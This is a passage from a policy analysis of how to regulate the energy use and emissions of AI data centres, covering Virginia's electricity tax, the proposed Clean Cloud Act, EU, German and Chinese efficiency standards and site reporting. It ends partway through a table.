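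Households in Virginia can see the carbon price on their electricity bills. The state's largest utility planned to add about $13 a month to bills for its permits, and the state would spend nearly half of its permit revenue on rebates, according to *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers* (Aton, 2026). The governor's office even presented the return to RGGI as part of a package against high energy costs, in a press release that ARLnow published as *Governor Spanberger Signs Legislation to Address High Energy Costs & Rejoin RGGI* (2026). Other RGGI members can also spend their windfall on cutting emissions or on lowering bills, according to *Climate cash is about to pour into East Coast states. Here's why* (Aton and Zhang, 2026).

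In 2024 about 62 per cent of voters in Washington State also rejected a proposal to repeal its carbon market, although the state's voters had turned down carbon taxes in 2016 and 2018. Charges on household fuel do badly, but prices on power plants and factories have often survived, so Yglesias is too pessimistic when he calls carbon pricing "deader than the dodo". Virginia, which has more of the largest data centres than any other state, now has a carbon price of this second kind.

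### A data-centre tax that ignores carbon

The other half of the premise, that voters dislike data centres, is easier to confirm. Kiplinger's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Data Center Power Consumption Tax* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 71 per cent of Americans opposed the construction of AI data centres in their area, 48 per cent of them strongly. In November 2026, voters approved about 40 local measures restricting data centres. Piotrowski's *The U.S. needs a clean energy standard for AI data centers* (2026) also cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress.

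But people can dislike data centres without wanting them to pay for carbon. Residents complain about noise, water and electricity bills, and politicians have mostly responded to the complaints about electricity bills. In September 2026 the House of Representatives voted 417 to 3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would make data centres pay for grid upgrades, as Hale reports in *Bill to make AI data centers pay for power grid upgrades* (2026). Martin Heinrich, a Democratic senator, blocked it the next day because he thought it did not go far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*. His alternative concentrates on the cost of transmission lines, as Latitude Media explains in *One Senate Democrat's answer to Trump's ratepayer protection pledge*. Piotrowski points out that the House bill has nothing on clean energy.

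Virginia has come closest to testing Yglesias's idea. The Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) charges data centres 1.1 cents for every kilowatt-hour they use from July 2026 to July 2028. The tax also covers qualifying power that data centres generate themselves, according to the law firm Williams Mullen's *Virginia Budget Creates New Electricity Consumption Tax for Data Centers* (2026), so they cannot avoid it by running gas turbines on site. Kiplinger says it appears to be the first tax of its kind in the country.

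Like any flat electricity tax, Virginia's is a poor substitute for a carbon price. The rate amounts to $27.50 a tonne on gas power but about $12 a tonne on coal power, and wind and solar power get no discount. The Virginian opinion blog Bacon's Rebellion made this complaint in a piece titled *Data Centers Will Pay Same Tax on Solar Power as on Coal*. The revenue goes to the state's general fund. Virginia also kept a sales-tax exemption for data-centre equipment that costs it between $1.6 billion and nearly $2 billion a year, about three times what the new tax can raise.

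The state refunds anything the tax raises above $600 million a year, a cap that data centres would reach at about 55 TWh of annual use. News From The States puts their power demand at about 5,050 megawatts in 2024, based on forecasts of peak load. If they drew that much all year, they would use 44 TWh, so growth of about a quarter would bring them to the cap. Further growth would add nothing to the industry's total payment, and E&E News reports that the refunds would be proportionate. If use reached 100 TWh, the average rate would fall to 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour.

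The IMF estimates that a charge based on the damage data centres do might be 3.2 cents per kilowatt-hour for their effect on the climate, or 5.2 cents with air pollution included, and that it could raise as much as $18 billion a year worldwide. At $85 a tonne, the lower rate would be right for a grid that emits about 376 grams per kilowatt-hour, but too high for much cleaner grids and too low for much dirtier ones.

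The suggested credits for clean-power contracts would correct some of this, but only if the contracts change what power plants do. If a data centre signs a contract with an old dam and the dam's former customers use gas power instead, the data centre's tax falls but total emissions stay the same, so a useful credit has to exclude such contracts.

### The Clean Cloud Act

The *Clean Cloud Act of 2025* (S. 1475), a bill before the US Senate, addresses both problems. It would charge data centres and cryptocurrency mines according to the carbon intensity of their electricity. The Democrats Sheldon Whitehouse and John Fetterman introduced it in April 2025. It would cover any facility with more than 100 kilowatts of computing equipment. That threshold is a thousandth of the size of the AI site in the IEA's example, so the bill would also reach many small firms.

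The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would work out the fee in three steps:

1. It determines the carbon intensity of the facility's grid power, using the average mix of the utilities that supply it and any clean-power contracts that pass the bill's tests. It assesses on-site power plants separately.
2. It compares the result with a regional baseline. In 2026 the baseline equals the region's average carbon intensity. It then falls each year by 11 per cent of the 2026 level, and in 2035 it drops to zero.
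3. It charges for emissions above the baseline. The fee starts at $20 a tonne in 2026 and rises each year by inflation plus $10.

The utility pays the fee for grid power. It may recover the money only from data centres and crypto mines, and if it raises other customers' rates to cover the fee, it owes a fine of twice the amount. This suits the politics Yglesias describes, because households should see no charge. The rule would be hard to enforce because utilities raise rates for many reasons at once. The data centre pays the fee for power generated on site. The bill treats a company that leases space in a shared building as the owner if that space passes the 100-kilowatt threshold, so the company that chooses the servers has a reason to care about the fee.

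The tests for clean-power contracts aim to exclude cases like the old dam:

- **New power.** The plant must have started no more than 36 months before the data centre. The bill also accepts some older sources, including plants that would otherwise close, power that would otherwise go to waste, recent increases in a plant's capacity, and contracts that predate the law.
- **Same time.** Until the end of 2027, the plant must generate the power in the calendar year in which the data centre uses it. From 2028 it must do so in the same hour, either for direct use or to charge a battery that serves the site.
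- **Same region.** The plant must connect to the grid in the data centre's region, or its owner must prove that the power physically reaches the site.
- **No double claims.** Only that data centre may count the power, and it must retire the matching certificates.

The hourly test is demanding. A company can currently buy enough solar power to match its yearly electricity use while its servers run on gas-fired power at night. Under the bill, it would need batteries, wind, nuclear power or another source for those hours.

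The bill gives 25 per cent of the revenue to programmes that lower household energy costs and 70 per cent to long-duration storage and zero-carbon plants that can run most of the year. The text assigns 3 per cent to administration, but the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's summary, *The Clean Cloud Act*, puts the figure at 5 per cent.

Whitehouse told Axios that the bill was a "marker for where this industry needs to be", and the outlet gave it a near-zero chance of passing in the current Congress. *S. 1475 (119th) Congressional Activities*, from the bill tracker PolicySoup, shows it still in committee, with no hearings or amendments. Congressional records list no action on the House version, H.R. 6179, since its introduction in November 2025. Both bills lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027. Any successor would need new dates, since the EPA was supposed to publish the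 first baselines by the end of 2025.

### What the baseline does

The baseline makes the fee much weaker than a carbon tax at the same rate. Let t be the fee per tonne, e the carbon intensity of the facility's power, b the baseline, and k the megawatt-hours it uses, with both intensities in tonnes per megawatt-hour. As long as e is above b,

**fee = t × (e − b) × k = (t × e × k) − (t × b × k)**

The first term on the right is an ordinary carbon tax on all the facility's emissions. The second is a rebate for every megawatt-hour it uses. An operator that switches to cleaner power saves as much as it would under the full tax, because the rebate does not depend on e. But an operator that uses less power also loses some of its rebate.

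A data centre that draws a steady 100 megawatts uses 876,000 megawatt-hours a year. In 2030 the fee would be $60 a tonne, ignoring inflation, and the baseline would have fallen by 44 per cent to 224 grams per kilowatt-hour. If the grid still emitted 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, a full carbon tax would cost the data centre $21.0 million. The rebate would be worth $11.8 million, so the facility would owe $9.3 million. Cutting the carbon intensity of its power by a tenth would save $2.1 million under either system, but cutting its electricity use by a tenth would save $2.1 million under the tax and only $0.9 million under the bill.

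| Year | Fee per tonne | Baseline, grams per kWh | Bill's charge on one more megawatt-hour | Full carbon tax on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $20 | 400 | $0 | $8 |
| 2027 | $30 | 356 | $1.32 | $12 |
| 2030 | $60 | 224 | $10.56 | $24 |
| 2034 | $100 | 48 | $35.20 | $40 |
| 2035 | $110 | 0 | $44 | $44 |

Operators therefore have little incentive to save power for most of the period in which companies will build the data centres now on order. In 2030, an operator would still run computing that earned it $15 per megawatt-hour above its other costs, even if the emissions from each megawatt-hour did $24 of damage.

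Limits on the average carbon intensity of motor fuel have the same problem. In *Greenhouse Gas Reductions under Low Carbon Fuel Standards?*, Holland, Hughes and Knittel (2009) showed that such a limit taxes fuels dirtier than the standard and subsidises cleaner ones, so it cannot produce the efficient outcome and may increase total emissions. In their simulations of a national standard, avoiding a tonne of emissions cost $307 to $2,272 on average, compared with $60 to $868 under a cost-effective policy.

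The Clean Cloud Act contains a similar subsidy. If the 100-megawatt data centre expanded in 2030 and ran the new servers entirely on qualifying clean power, each extra megawatt-hour would lower its fee by $13.44. The fee cannot fall below zero, so the subsidy is more limited than in a fuel standard, and a facility has no incentive to become cleaner once it reaches the baseline. On the grid in the table, the data centre could avoid the fee by covering 11 per cent of its use with qualifying power in 2027 and 44 per cent in 2030. In practice, the bill works like a clean-power requirement that a company can pay to avoid.

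How much the bill would raise also depends on how fast the grid gets cleaner. If a region's carbon intensity fell as fast as the baseline, a facility using power of average intensity would owe nothing. That pace is unlikely in most places, since the IEA's projections imply that the carbon intensity of data centres' electricity worldwide will fall by only about 15 per cent by the end of the decade. Where a grid gets ahead of schedule, the bill replaces the baseline with the grid's actual intensity. If a region reached 150 grams in 2030, a data centre there with gas turbines at 400 grams would pay for 250 grams rather than the 176 grams above the scheduled baseline.

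Using average intensity creates another gap. On the half-gas grid described earlier, the average intensity is 200 grams but the marginal intensity is 400. Even in 2035, with the baseline at zero, the bill would charge for only half the emissions the new demand causes. Yglesias accepts that emissions are hard to attribute to a particular data centre but thinks the calculation need not be perfect. An error this large would still matter to a company deciding where to build.

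### One sector pays

Most economists would object to any of these charges, however well designed, because equal emissions elsewhere would not be charged. The IMF estimates that data centres and crypto mines together cause nearly 1 per cent of global emissions, so a charge on them would leave out about 99 per cent. A data centre would pay, while a neighbour drawing the same power from the same grid would not. A company could also avoid part of the charge by moving some of its computing from its servers to its customers' laptops.

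Despite this objection, charging firm B alone can be better than charging neither firm. In the earlier example, cutting all 50 tonnes at firm B cost five times as much as a general price, but a charge does not require a fixed number of tonnes to be cut. If firm B alone faced a price of $80 a tonne, it would cut 10 tonnes at a cost of $400 and pay the charge on the rest. If each tonne does $80 of damage, those cuts prevent $800 of harm, so society gains $400. A general price would still do better, because it would also lead to the cheap cuts at firm A.

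This reply holds only if the activity does not move to someone who does not pay and the charge does not exceed the damage. At $110 a tonne in 2035, the Clean Cloud Act's fee would be well below the $190 that Muller uses, but nearly three times the $39 in the IMF's estimate of the harm from AI's extra emissions.

Supporters also have reasons for starting with data centres. Whitehouse told Axios that technology companies "have more money than God" and can readily pay for clean energy. That is an argument about fairness and does not show that their emissions are cheap to cut. Timing is a better argument. Companies are now deciding where to put many new buildings and how to power them, and these choices are hard to reverse. A charge can affect plans for a new gas plant, whereas the owner of an existing plant can only run it less or close it early. A charge would also partly offset the tax exemptions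 that many data centres receive, whose benefits the IMF considers unclear at best.

None of this justifies a second carbon charge where a general one already works. Under a binding cap on power-plant emissions, the waterbed effect would cancel any cut from the extra charge. The case for charging data centres alone is much stronger in places such as Texas and Ohio, where power plants pay nothing for the carbon dioxide they emit.

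## The case for efficiency standards

A charge on emissions saves energy only if someone who pays it can also reduce energy use. In many data centres, one company owns the cooling equipment and another pays for the electricity, so upgrades that would quickly recover their cost may never be made. Efficiency standards avoid this problem by requiring a minimum level of performance, whoever pays the bill. Their supporters believe there is a large "efficiency gap" between the energy-saving investments that would pay for themselves and the ones companies make.

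### Why companies might pass over cheap savings

Suppose a landlord runs a colocation building where the tenants' servers draw 10 megawatts and the cooling and other overheads draw 4. Better cooling would cost $4 million, last 15 years and cut the overheads to 3 megawatts. That would save 8,760 megawatt-hours a year, worth about $1.2 million at the average American commercial price of $134 per megawatt-hour, so the cooling would pay for itself in under three and a half years. But the tenants pay for the power, which creates what economists call a split incentive. The landlord would spend $4 million and save nothing, and a tenant with a three-year lease has little reason to buy cooling for someone else's building.

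A carbon price would not solve the problem. At $80 a tonne, it would add $32 to the cost of a megawatt-hour of gas power. The better cooling would then save another $280,000 a year, but those savings would also go to the tenants.

The landlord could recover the cost through higher rent if tenants knew how much they would save, but tenants often cannot compare one building's efficiency with another's. A building also lasts for decades, while a lease or a set of chips may last only a few years, so a company that builds in a hurry can leave later users with poor cooling that is expensive to replace. A standard that applies at the design stage avoids this cheaply.

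The possible savings are large. The European Commission's *Establishment of a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), a draft regulation, estimates that the average European site has a PUE of 1.6 and that the best available technology could bring the average down to 1.2. A site that made this improvement would use 25 per cent less electricity for the same computing.

### How large is the gap?

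Studies of commercial property support the argument about split incentives. *Utilities Included* (Jessoe, Papineau and Rapson, 2020) compared businesses that pay their own electricity bills with businesses whose rent includes electricity. In hot weather, the largest firms used up to 14 per cent less electricity if they paid their own bills. Waste also occurs inside companies, where the department that orders servers may never see the power bill. *Zombie/Comatose Servers Redux* (Koomey and Taylor, 2017) examined 16,000 corporate servers and found that a quarter had done no useful work for at least six months.

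The evidence for a gap across the whole economy is weaker. Much of it comes from engineering estimates such as McKinsey's *Unlocking Energy Efficiency in the U.S. Economy* (2009), which calculated that the United States could spend $520 billion on efficiency and save $1.2 trillion. *Is There an Energy Efficiency Gap?* (Allcott and Greenstone, 2012) argues that such estimates tend to leave out costs that are hard to observe. For a data centre, these would include the risk that new cooling equipment fails and shuts down the servers.

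Estimates of the savings can also be wrong. *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?* (Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram, 2018) studied a programme that insulated homes in Michigan, using a sample of more than 30,000 households. The engineers' model predicted more than three times the savings that occurred, and the work cost about twice what the saved energy was worth. Homes are very different from data centres, but the result is a reason not to base a standard on predicted savings alone.

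AI companies also have a strong reason to save energy without being told to, because many of them cannot get as much power as they want. A site with a 100-megawatt connection can run 77 megawatts of servers at a PUE of 1.3 and 83 megawatts at 1.2, so better cooling lets the operator sell 8 per cent more computing. Google, which owns many of the buildings it uses, reports an average PUE of about 1.1. The gap is therefore likely to be widest in leased buildings and older corporate server rooms, and narrowest in the huge new sites that account for much of AI's growth.

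### The European Union's label

The European Union is starting with grades and plans to add limits later. The Commission adopted its rating scheme on 21 September 2026, subject to two months of scrutiny by the European Parliament and the Council. CircleID's *EU Sets Sustainability Labels for Larger Data Centers* and Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), which covers the July draft, describe how it works:

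1. Operators of sites with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment report their energy and water use to a European database.
2. The database calculates each site's PUE and its water usage effectiveness (WUE), the litres of water it takes in for each kilowatt-hour its computing equipment uses.
3. Each measure receives a grade from A to G. A PUE of 1.15 or lower earns an A, and anything above 1.90 earns a G. For water, the A grade ends at 0.1 litres and the G grade begins above 1.0.
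4. The database generates a public label, valid for one year. The first labels are due by 15 August 2027.

The label also covers where the site's electricity comes from, whether it is ready to supply waste heat to neighbours, and whether it can adjust its power use when the grid is under strain. The label sets no limits, but Linklaters expects banks, public buyers and future EU laws to use the grades, so a poor grade could cost an operator money.

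An operator that improves its water grade may worsen its energy grade, because evaporative cooling usually saves electricity but consumes water. CCIA, a technology trade association, raises this among several complaints in *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (2026). Microsoft had lobbied for a looser water scale, with an A below 0.3 litres and the lowest grade above 2.0, according to CircleID. *EU EED labeling scheme* (Dietrich and Rahkonen, 2025), written for Uptime Institute, a company that certifies data centres, proposes limiting water use only where water is scarce.

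Under the July draft, an operator can support its basic clean-power claim with certificates from a plant in a connected electricity market, even if that plant generates power at a different time of day than the site uses it. Mereu (2026) criticises the label for this in *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole*. A separate indicator recognises new plants whose output matches the site's use in time. Annual matching, which the Clean Cloud Act would end in 2028, has a similar problem.

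### From grades to limits

Compulsory minimum standards would come next. EY, AIT & Borderstep Institute's *Assessment of next steps to promote the energy performance and sustainability* (2025), a report for the European Commission, proposed options including minimum requirements for energy, water, waste heat and renewable power. The Commission then ordered a second study, which began in January 2026 and should take about 24 months, according to its *Minimum performance standards for EU data centres*. The Commission plans to propose a law in the second quarter of 2027, so it may have to choose the limits before the study ends.

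Efficiency standards could be expensive. Draft standards that the Commission presented in June 2025 would have required a PUE of 1.5 by 2030 from sites that opened before 2027. Dietrich and Rahkonen estimate that companies would have to refit or replace at least 40 per cent of existing data-centre space, more than 600 facilities, within about four years. But they extrapolate from reports covering only 20 to 30 per cent of Europe's data-centre space. Three-quarters of the reported space was in France, Germany and the Netherlands, and warm countries, where cooling is harder, were underrepresented. In *EU label and performance value proposals move ahead*, Dietrich (2025) asks the Commission to wait for three years of data before settling the limits. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2026) opposes any minimum standards at this stage.

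Environmental groups want the Commission to go ahead. The Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament is urging citizens to answer the Commission's consultation through a campaign page, *Tell Europe* (2026). But the EU also wants to triple its data-centre capacity within five to seven years, and Euronews' *EU wants more data centres but won't force new green commitments* (2026) describes a leaked plan for a voluntary agreement with the industry.

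Even strict standards might not stop total electricity use from rising. CircleID reports a Commission estimate that European data centres used 68 TWh in 2024 and could eventually use 114 TWh. If the higher figure assumes no improvement in PUE, moving every site from 1.6 to 1.2 would reduce it to about 86 TWh, which is still more than in 2024. If efficiency makes computing cheaper, people may also use more of it, which economists call the rebound effect.

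### Limits in Germany, China and the United States

Germany already has legal limits. According to Greenpeace, the country's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 requires data centres that open from July 2026 to have a PUE of 1.2, and existing ones to reach 1.5 by 2027 and 1.3 by 2030. In *Gesetz zur Beschleunigung der Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie*, a comment for the environmental research group Öko-Institut, Gröger (2026) calls the act an important basis for making data centres more efficient.

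The government has since tried to loosen the act. In November 2025, ministers said they would cut it back to what EU law requires, with a special focus on data centres, according to LobbyControl, which tracks corporate influence. The economy ministry's draft of April 2026 would raise the two limits for existing sites to 1.6 and 1.4, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) reports, and Greenpeace describes a similar loosening of about 0.1 for new ones.

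It is less clear how much of this survived in the bill the cabinet approved on 24 June. *EnefG Amendment Eases Data Center Efficiency Rules* (Langer, 2026) describes higher PUE limits, later deadlines and a higher size threshold. Yet two days before the decision, the internet industry association eco (2026) complained that the text still had a limit of 1.2. Both could be right if ministers relaxed the limits for existing sites and kept the 1.2 limit for new sites. Bitkom (2026), another industry group, welcomed the bill as a partial correction but thought negotiations between ministries had made the data-centre rules worse.

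China has a national limit on data centres' PUE and stricter targets for large new ones. A mandatory standard in force since November 2022 defines three grades, with maximum PUEs of 1.2, 1.3 and 1.5. In July 2024 the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's economic planning agency, set a target of 1.25 for large new data centres by the end of 2025 and 1.2 for those in designated national computing hubs.

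| Rule | New sites | Existing sites |
|---|---|---|
| German law of 2023 | 1.2 | 1.5 by 2027, 1.3 by 2030 |
| German ministry draft, April 2026 | about 1.3 | 1.6 by 2027, 1.4 by 2030 |
| EU draft standards, June 2025 | separate design limits from 2027 | 1.5 by 2030 |
| Chinese action plan, 2024 | 1.25, or 1.2 in hubs | national average below 1.5 by the end of 2025 |

Beijing's city government added a financial penalty in 2021. Data centres with a PUE above 1.4 pay an extra 0.2 yuan (about 3 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, and those above 1.8 pay an extra 0.5 yuan. The penalty encourages operators to improve mostly when they are near a threshold. A site that uses 100 million kilowatt-hours a year avoids 20 million yuan in annual penalties by lowering its PUE from 1.41 to 1.40, but saves nothing more in penalties by lowering it to 1.20.

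The United States regulates data centres mainly through general rules for large buildings. One type, the building performance standard, sets deadlines for existing buildings to meet targets for energy, water or emissions, and tightens the targets over time. New York City, for example, limits emissions per square foot and fines owners $268 for each tonne above the limit. In *Voters are Mad about Data Centers, One Policy Offers a Way Forward*, an article from the Institute for Market Transformation, DeSousa (2026) counts seven such standards that cover data centres, eight that do not mention them, and one, in St. Louis, that exempts them. DeSousa argues that extending these standards would reduce peak demand and help keep electricity affordable, a benefit that a carbon price does not offer.

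But a limit per square foot suits offices better than data centres. If an operator fits twice as many servers into a room, the room does twice the computing and uses about twice the energy per square foot. It would then look less efficient, even if each unit of computing took less energy than before.

### How a better data centre can get a worse score

PUE has a related flaw, because it doesn't measure how much work the servers do. Suppose computing equipment draws 10 megawatts and overheads draw 2, for a total of 12 megawatts and a PUE of 1.20. The operator then installs new servers that do the same work with 8 megawatts. They produce less heat, so the overheads fall to 1.8 megawatts. Total use falls by 18 per cent, but the PUE rises to 1.225.

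This happens because part of the overhead is fixed. The numbers fit a building that needs 1 megawatt of overhead regardless of server load, plus 0.1 megawatts for each megawatt of servers. The new equipment therefore reduced server energy by 20 per cent but overhead by only 10 per cent. A strict limit of 1.2 would allow the site with its old equipment but prohibit it with the more efficient equipment.

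PUE can also improve while a site's total energy use rises. If the operator of the original site lets its server rooms get warmer, the cooling system uses less energy, but the small fans inside the servers work harder, and PUE counts those fans as computing equipment. If the overheads fall by 0.5 megawatts and the fans use an extra 0.6, the site's PUE improves even though it uses 0.1 megawatts more power.

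| Site | Computing equipment (MW) | Overheads (MW) | Total (MW) | PUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 1.20 |
| More efficient servers | 8.0 | 1.8 | 9.8 | 1.225 |
| Warmer rooms, faster fans | 10.6 | 1.5 | 12.1 | 1.14 |

All three sites do the same amount of useful work, but only the one that uses the most electricity would get an A rating from the EU.

The EU label has no measure that would correct this ranking. In April 2026, Uptime Institute complained that the draft regulation "does not address IT infrastructure efficiency" (*Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues*, 2026). Dietrich and Rahkonen had earlier objected to the heading "energy efficiency" above the PUE scale, because an international standard defines efficiency as the work delivered per unit of energy. The trade body EUDCA considers PUE the best overall measure so far, but also suggests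 adding measures of how heavily companies use their servers and how much work the servers do per unit of energy.

### What a better measure would need

Two of Dietrich and Rahkonen's suggestions would be fairly easy to adopt. Operators could report the share of their servers that run at less than 10 per cent of capacity and the share with power-saving functions switched on. These figures would reveal idle machines, which PUE can hide. Switching off idle servers may even worsen an operator's PUE, for the same reason as in the example above.

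Measuring the work itself is harder. Dietrich and Rahkonen propose requiring operators, from the 2028 operating year, to report the computing capacity of ordinary servers and AI servers separately, along with storage capacity, using existing methods for all three. However, capacity is only the most work a machine could do, so regulators would also need to know how much of it the operator uses.

The regulator also has to request data from the right company. In a colocation building the tenants own the servers, and two landlords told Uptime Institute that fewer than 5 per cent of their tenants had given them capacity figures. Uptime Institute would therefore require the servers' owners to report. The Commission can revisit the question in its first review of the label, due by the end of 2028, when it may consider adding indicators for computing equipment.

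A minimum efficiency standard for AI chips would also be hard to set, because which chip is most efficient depends on the task. To comply with American export controls, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, gave the H20, its chip for the Chinese market, much less arithmetic power than its H100. By Nvidia's specifications, the H100 can do almost four times as much standard AI arithmetic per watt. But the H20 can move about twice as much data per watt between the processor and its memory, which often matters more when a finished model is answering users. A standard based on arithmetic per watt could therefore ban the H20 even for some uses it suits well.

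### Standards as trade barriers

China may have come close to such a ban. In March 2025 the *Financial Times* article *Nvidia's China sales face threat from Beijing's environmental curbs* reported that the country's planning agency was advising companies building or expanding data centres to use chips that met strict efficiency requirements. Nvidia's H20 did not meet them. According to the newspaper, officials had quietly discouraged large technology companies from buying the chip but had not strictly enforced the rules.

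Saving energy is a legitimate reason to prefer efficient chips, and the H20 performs poorly on arithmetic per watt. But the rule also suited China's policy of promoting domestic chipmakers. Later in 2025, Chinese authorities discouraged purchases of the H20 on security grounds, which suggests that energy was not their only concern. Whatever its motive, a government that defines "efficient" can choose a test that its own companies' chips pass. Foreign suppliers would struggle to prove discrimination while experts disagree about how to measure a chip's work.

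### Side effects seen in car standards

Efficiency standards for cars have a much longer record, and economists have studied their side effects closely. Tougher rules for new products can keep old ones in use. When a standard makes new cars more expensive, used cars become more valuable and owners scrap them later. Jacobsen and van Benthem (2015), in *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy*, estimate that this effect cancels 13 to 16 per cent of the fuel savings expected from American standards.

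Data centres could have the same problem. Suppose a company runs 10 megawatts of servers in an old building with a PUE of 1.6, which draws 16 megawatts. Without a standard, it would move them to a new building with a PUE of 1.3, which would draw 13 megawatts. A standard of 1.2 saves another megawatt if the company still moves. If the extra cost keeps it in the old building, it draws 3 megawatts more than it would have without the standard, until it moves. If more than a quarter of such companies stay, the standard increases total energy use. The EU plans standards for both new and existing sites. Covering existing sites would reduce the incentive to stay, but would also account for much of the cost that Uptime Institute warns about. The effect should be smaller in AI, where most new buildings add capacity rather than replace it.

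Companies can also improve their test results more than their products. The International Council on Clean Transportation, the research group that helped expose Volkswagen's diesel cheating, found in *From Laboratory to Road* (2019) that new European cars used about 8 per cent more fuel on the road than in official tests in 2001, and 39 per cent more in 2017. Manufacturers had learned to exploit leeway in the test rules, so much of the official improvement saved no fuel.

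The equivalent for data centres is a standard based on predictions. The German draft of April 2026 would have judged new buildings by their design PUE, which engineers calculate in advance, and the digital-rights group AlgorithmWatch (2026) wanted the ministry to restore the measured figure. The two figures can differ greatly. The building in the earlier example has a PUE of 1.20 with 10 megawatts of servers, but 1.35 if it attracts only 4 megawatts. A measured standard, however, penalises a landlord whose building is still filling up. *Data centre update*, by the German law firm Gleiss Lutz, notes that the cabinet's bill still judges PUE on annual averages, which many operators find difficult.

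Even a meter's position affects PUE. The EU's July draft measures computing energy at the server rack instead of upstream at the power distribution unit. This should make PUE scores slightly worse, although Linklaters expects it to improve them. If 2 per cent of the power is lost between the two points, the original site's PUE rises from 1.20 to about 1.22 with no change to the building.

Many car standards also vary with a vehicle's size or weight, which gives manufacturers a reason to change those too. Japan set easier fuel-economy targets for heavier cars. Ito and Sallee (2018) found in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* that manufacturers responded by adding an average of 110 kilograms to about 10 per cent of vehicles. Heavier cars use more fuel and are more dangerous to other people in a crash.

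The data-centre industry wants a similar adjustment for climate. CCIA objects that the EU applies the same scale to Finland and southern Spain, and the Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact's *Recommendations on the Draft Delegated Act on EU Data Centre Rating Scheme* (2026) warns that grades could reflect geography instead of how well an operator runs its site. This complaint is fair if the label is meant to compare operators. But data centres in hot places need more cooling, and an adjusted grade would hide that from a company deciding where to build. The Commission compromised by attaching an explanation of the local climate without adjusting the grade.

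### What cars suggest about the cost

Standards for cars have generally cost much more than fuel taxes that save the same amount of fuel. *Clearing the Air* (Austin and Dinan, 2005) estimated that eventually cutting American petrol use by 10 per cent would cost 58 to 71 per cent less with a petrol tax than with tighter standards. *Should a Vehicle Fuel Economy Standard Be Combined with an Economy-Wide Greenhouse Gas Emissions Constraint?* (Karplus, Paltsev and colleagues, 2013) estimated that a standard was at least 6 to 14 times less cost-effective than a fuel tax. The main reason is that a tax also leads people to drive less and affects cars already on the road, while a standard works only through new cars.

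The case for efficiency standards is stronger if buyers undervalue future fuel costs, and researchers disagree about how much they do. Allcott and Wozny's *Gasoline Prices, Fuel Economy, and the Energy Paradox* (2014) found that American buyers would pay 76 cents more for a car that saved a dollar of fuel over its life. Gillingham, Houde and van Benthem's *Consumer Myopia in Vehicle Purchases* (2021) studied what happened after manufacturers had to correct the fuel ratings of 1.6 million vehicles, and put the figure at 16 to 39 cents. If the lower estimate is right, a standard could save many drivers money.

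These results only partly apply to data centres. Large AI companies have engineers who calculate energy costs in detail, so they are less likely than car buyers to overlook them. Tenants in shared buildings are more like car buyers. For cars, a tax has an advantage largely because drivers can cut their mileage, so that advantage would be smaller for data centres if companies did nearly as much computing at a higher electricity price.

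Efficiency standards are a less precise way to cut carbon emissions from data centres than from cars, because the carbon intensity of electricity varies. A litre of petrol emits about the same amount of carbon dioxide wherever it is burned, but generating a megawatt-hour of electricity can emit anything from almost none to 930 kilograms. If a uniform standard makes operators everywhere spend $20 to save a megawatt-hour, avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide costs about $22 where the saving reduces coal power, $50 where it reduces gas power, and $400 on a grid whose marginal emissions are 50 kilograms per megawatt-hour.

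## The case for compulsory reporting and audits, and the burden on small firms

Avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide through an efficiency standard might cost $22 at one data centre and $400 at another. A regulator can't tell which site is which without knowing how much electricity each uses and where it comes from, and few operators publish these figures unless the law requires it. Supporters of compulsory measurement see it as a basis for other policies. Critics warn that the paperwork costs a small company much more, relative to its size, than it costs Google or Microsoft.

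People often run together three duties that differ in purpose and cost. European Union law contains all of them.

| Duty | What the company produces | Who must do it in the EU | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site reporting | yearly energy and water figures for one data centre | operators of sites with at least 500 kW of computing equipment | officials; the public gets totals and, from 2027, a label |
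| Energy audit | an inspection of the company's energy use and a list of possible savings | companies that use more than about 2,800 megawatt-hours of energy a year | the company, with a summary in its annual report |
| Model documentation | an estimate of the energy an AI model uses | developers of general-purpose models | the EU's AI Office, on request |

### Why measure at all?

Site reports give governments the figures they need to regulate data centres separately. The Environmental Protection Agency could not calculate the Clean Cloud Act's fee without knowing how much power each facility uses, and the European Commission can't sensibly choose a PUE limit without knowing what existing sites achieve. Tenants need the same figures to compare buildings. One advantage of a carbon tax on fuel is that it needs measurements only from fuel suppliers or power plants, so supporters of site reports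 go too far when they argue that no policy works without them.

An operator can't tell from an annual total what to fix. An energy auditor inspects the building and its equipment for problems such as idle servers or cold air that escapes before it reaches the servers, and estimates what each repair would cost and save. An audit helps a company that doesn't know where it wastes energy. It is much less useful to the landlord in the earlier example, who may know which cooling system to buy but would gain nothing from buying it.

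Model documentation can cover the energy use of individual models, which site reports and audits cannot reveal because a single model may run in dozens of buildings alongside other work. A customer choosing between two chatbots would need figures for each model, and developers have volunteered few. In *Misinformation by Omission* (2025), Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues estimated that 84 per cent of the AI use they tracked in May 2025 went to models whose developers had disclosed nothing about their environmental impact. Google has since reported, in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant uses 0.24 watt-hours. The figure is useful, but a median gives little indication of how much energy the heaviest requests use, and Google did not give the total for all prompts.

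### What happened when the EU made sites report

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires operators to report data including each site's total energy use, the energy its computing equipment uses, and its water, waste heat and renewable power. The first reports, covering 2023, were due by 15 September 2024, and later ones are due each May. In the first round, operators could leave out some figures they had no technical means of measuring if they explained why.

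The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025) counts reports from only 770 of an estimated 2,199 data centres.

| Country | Estimated data centres | Sites that reported | Share |
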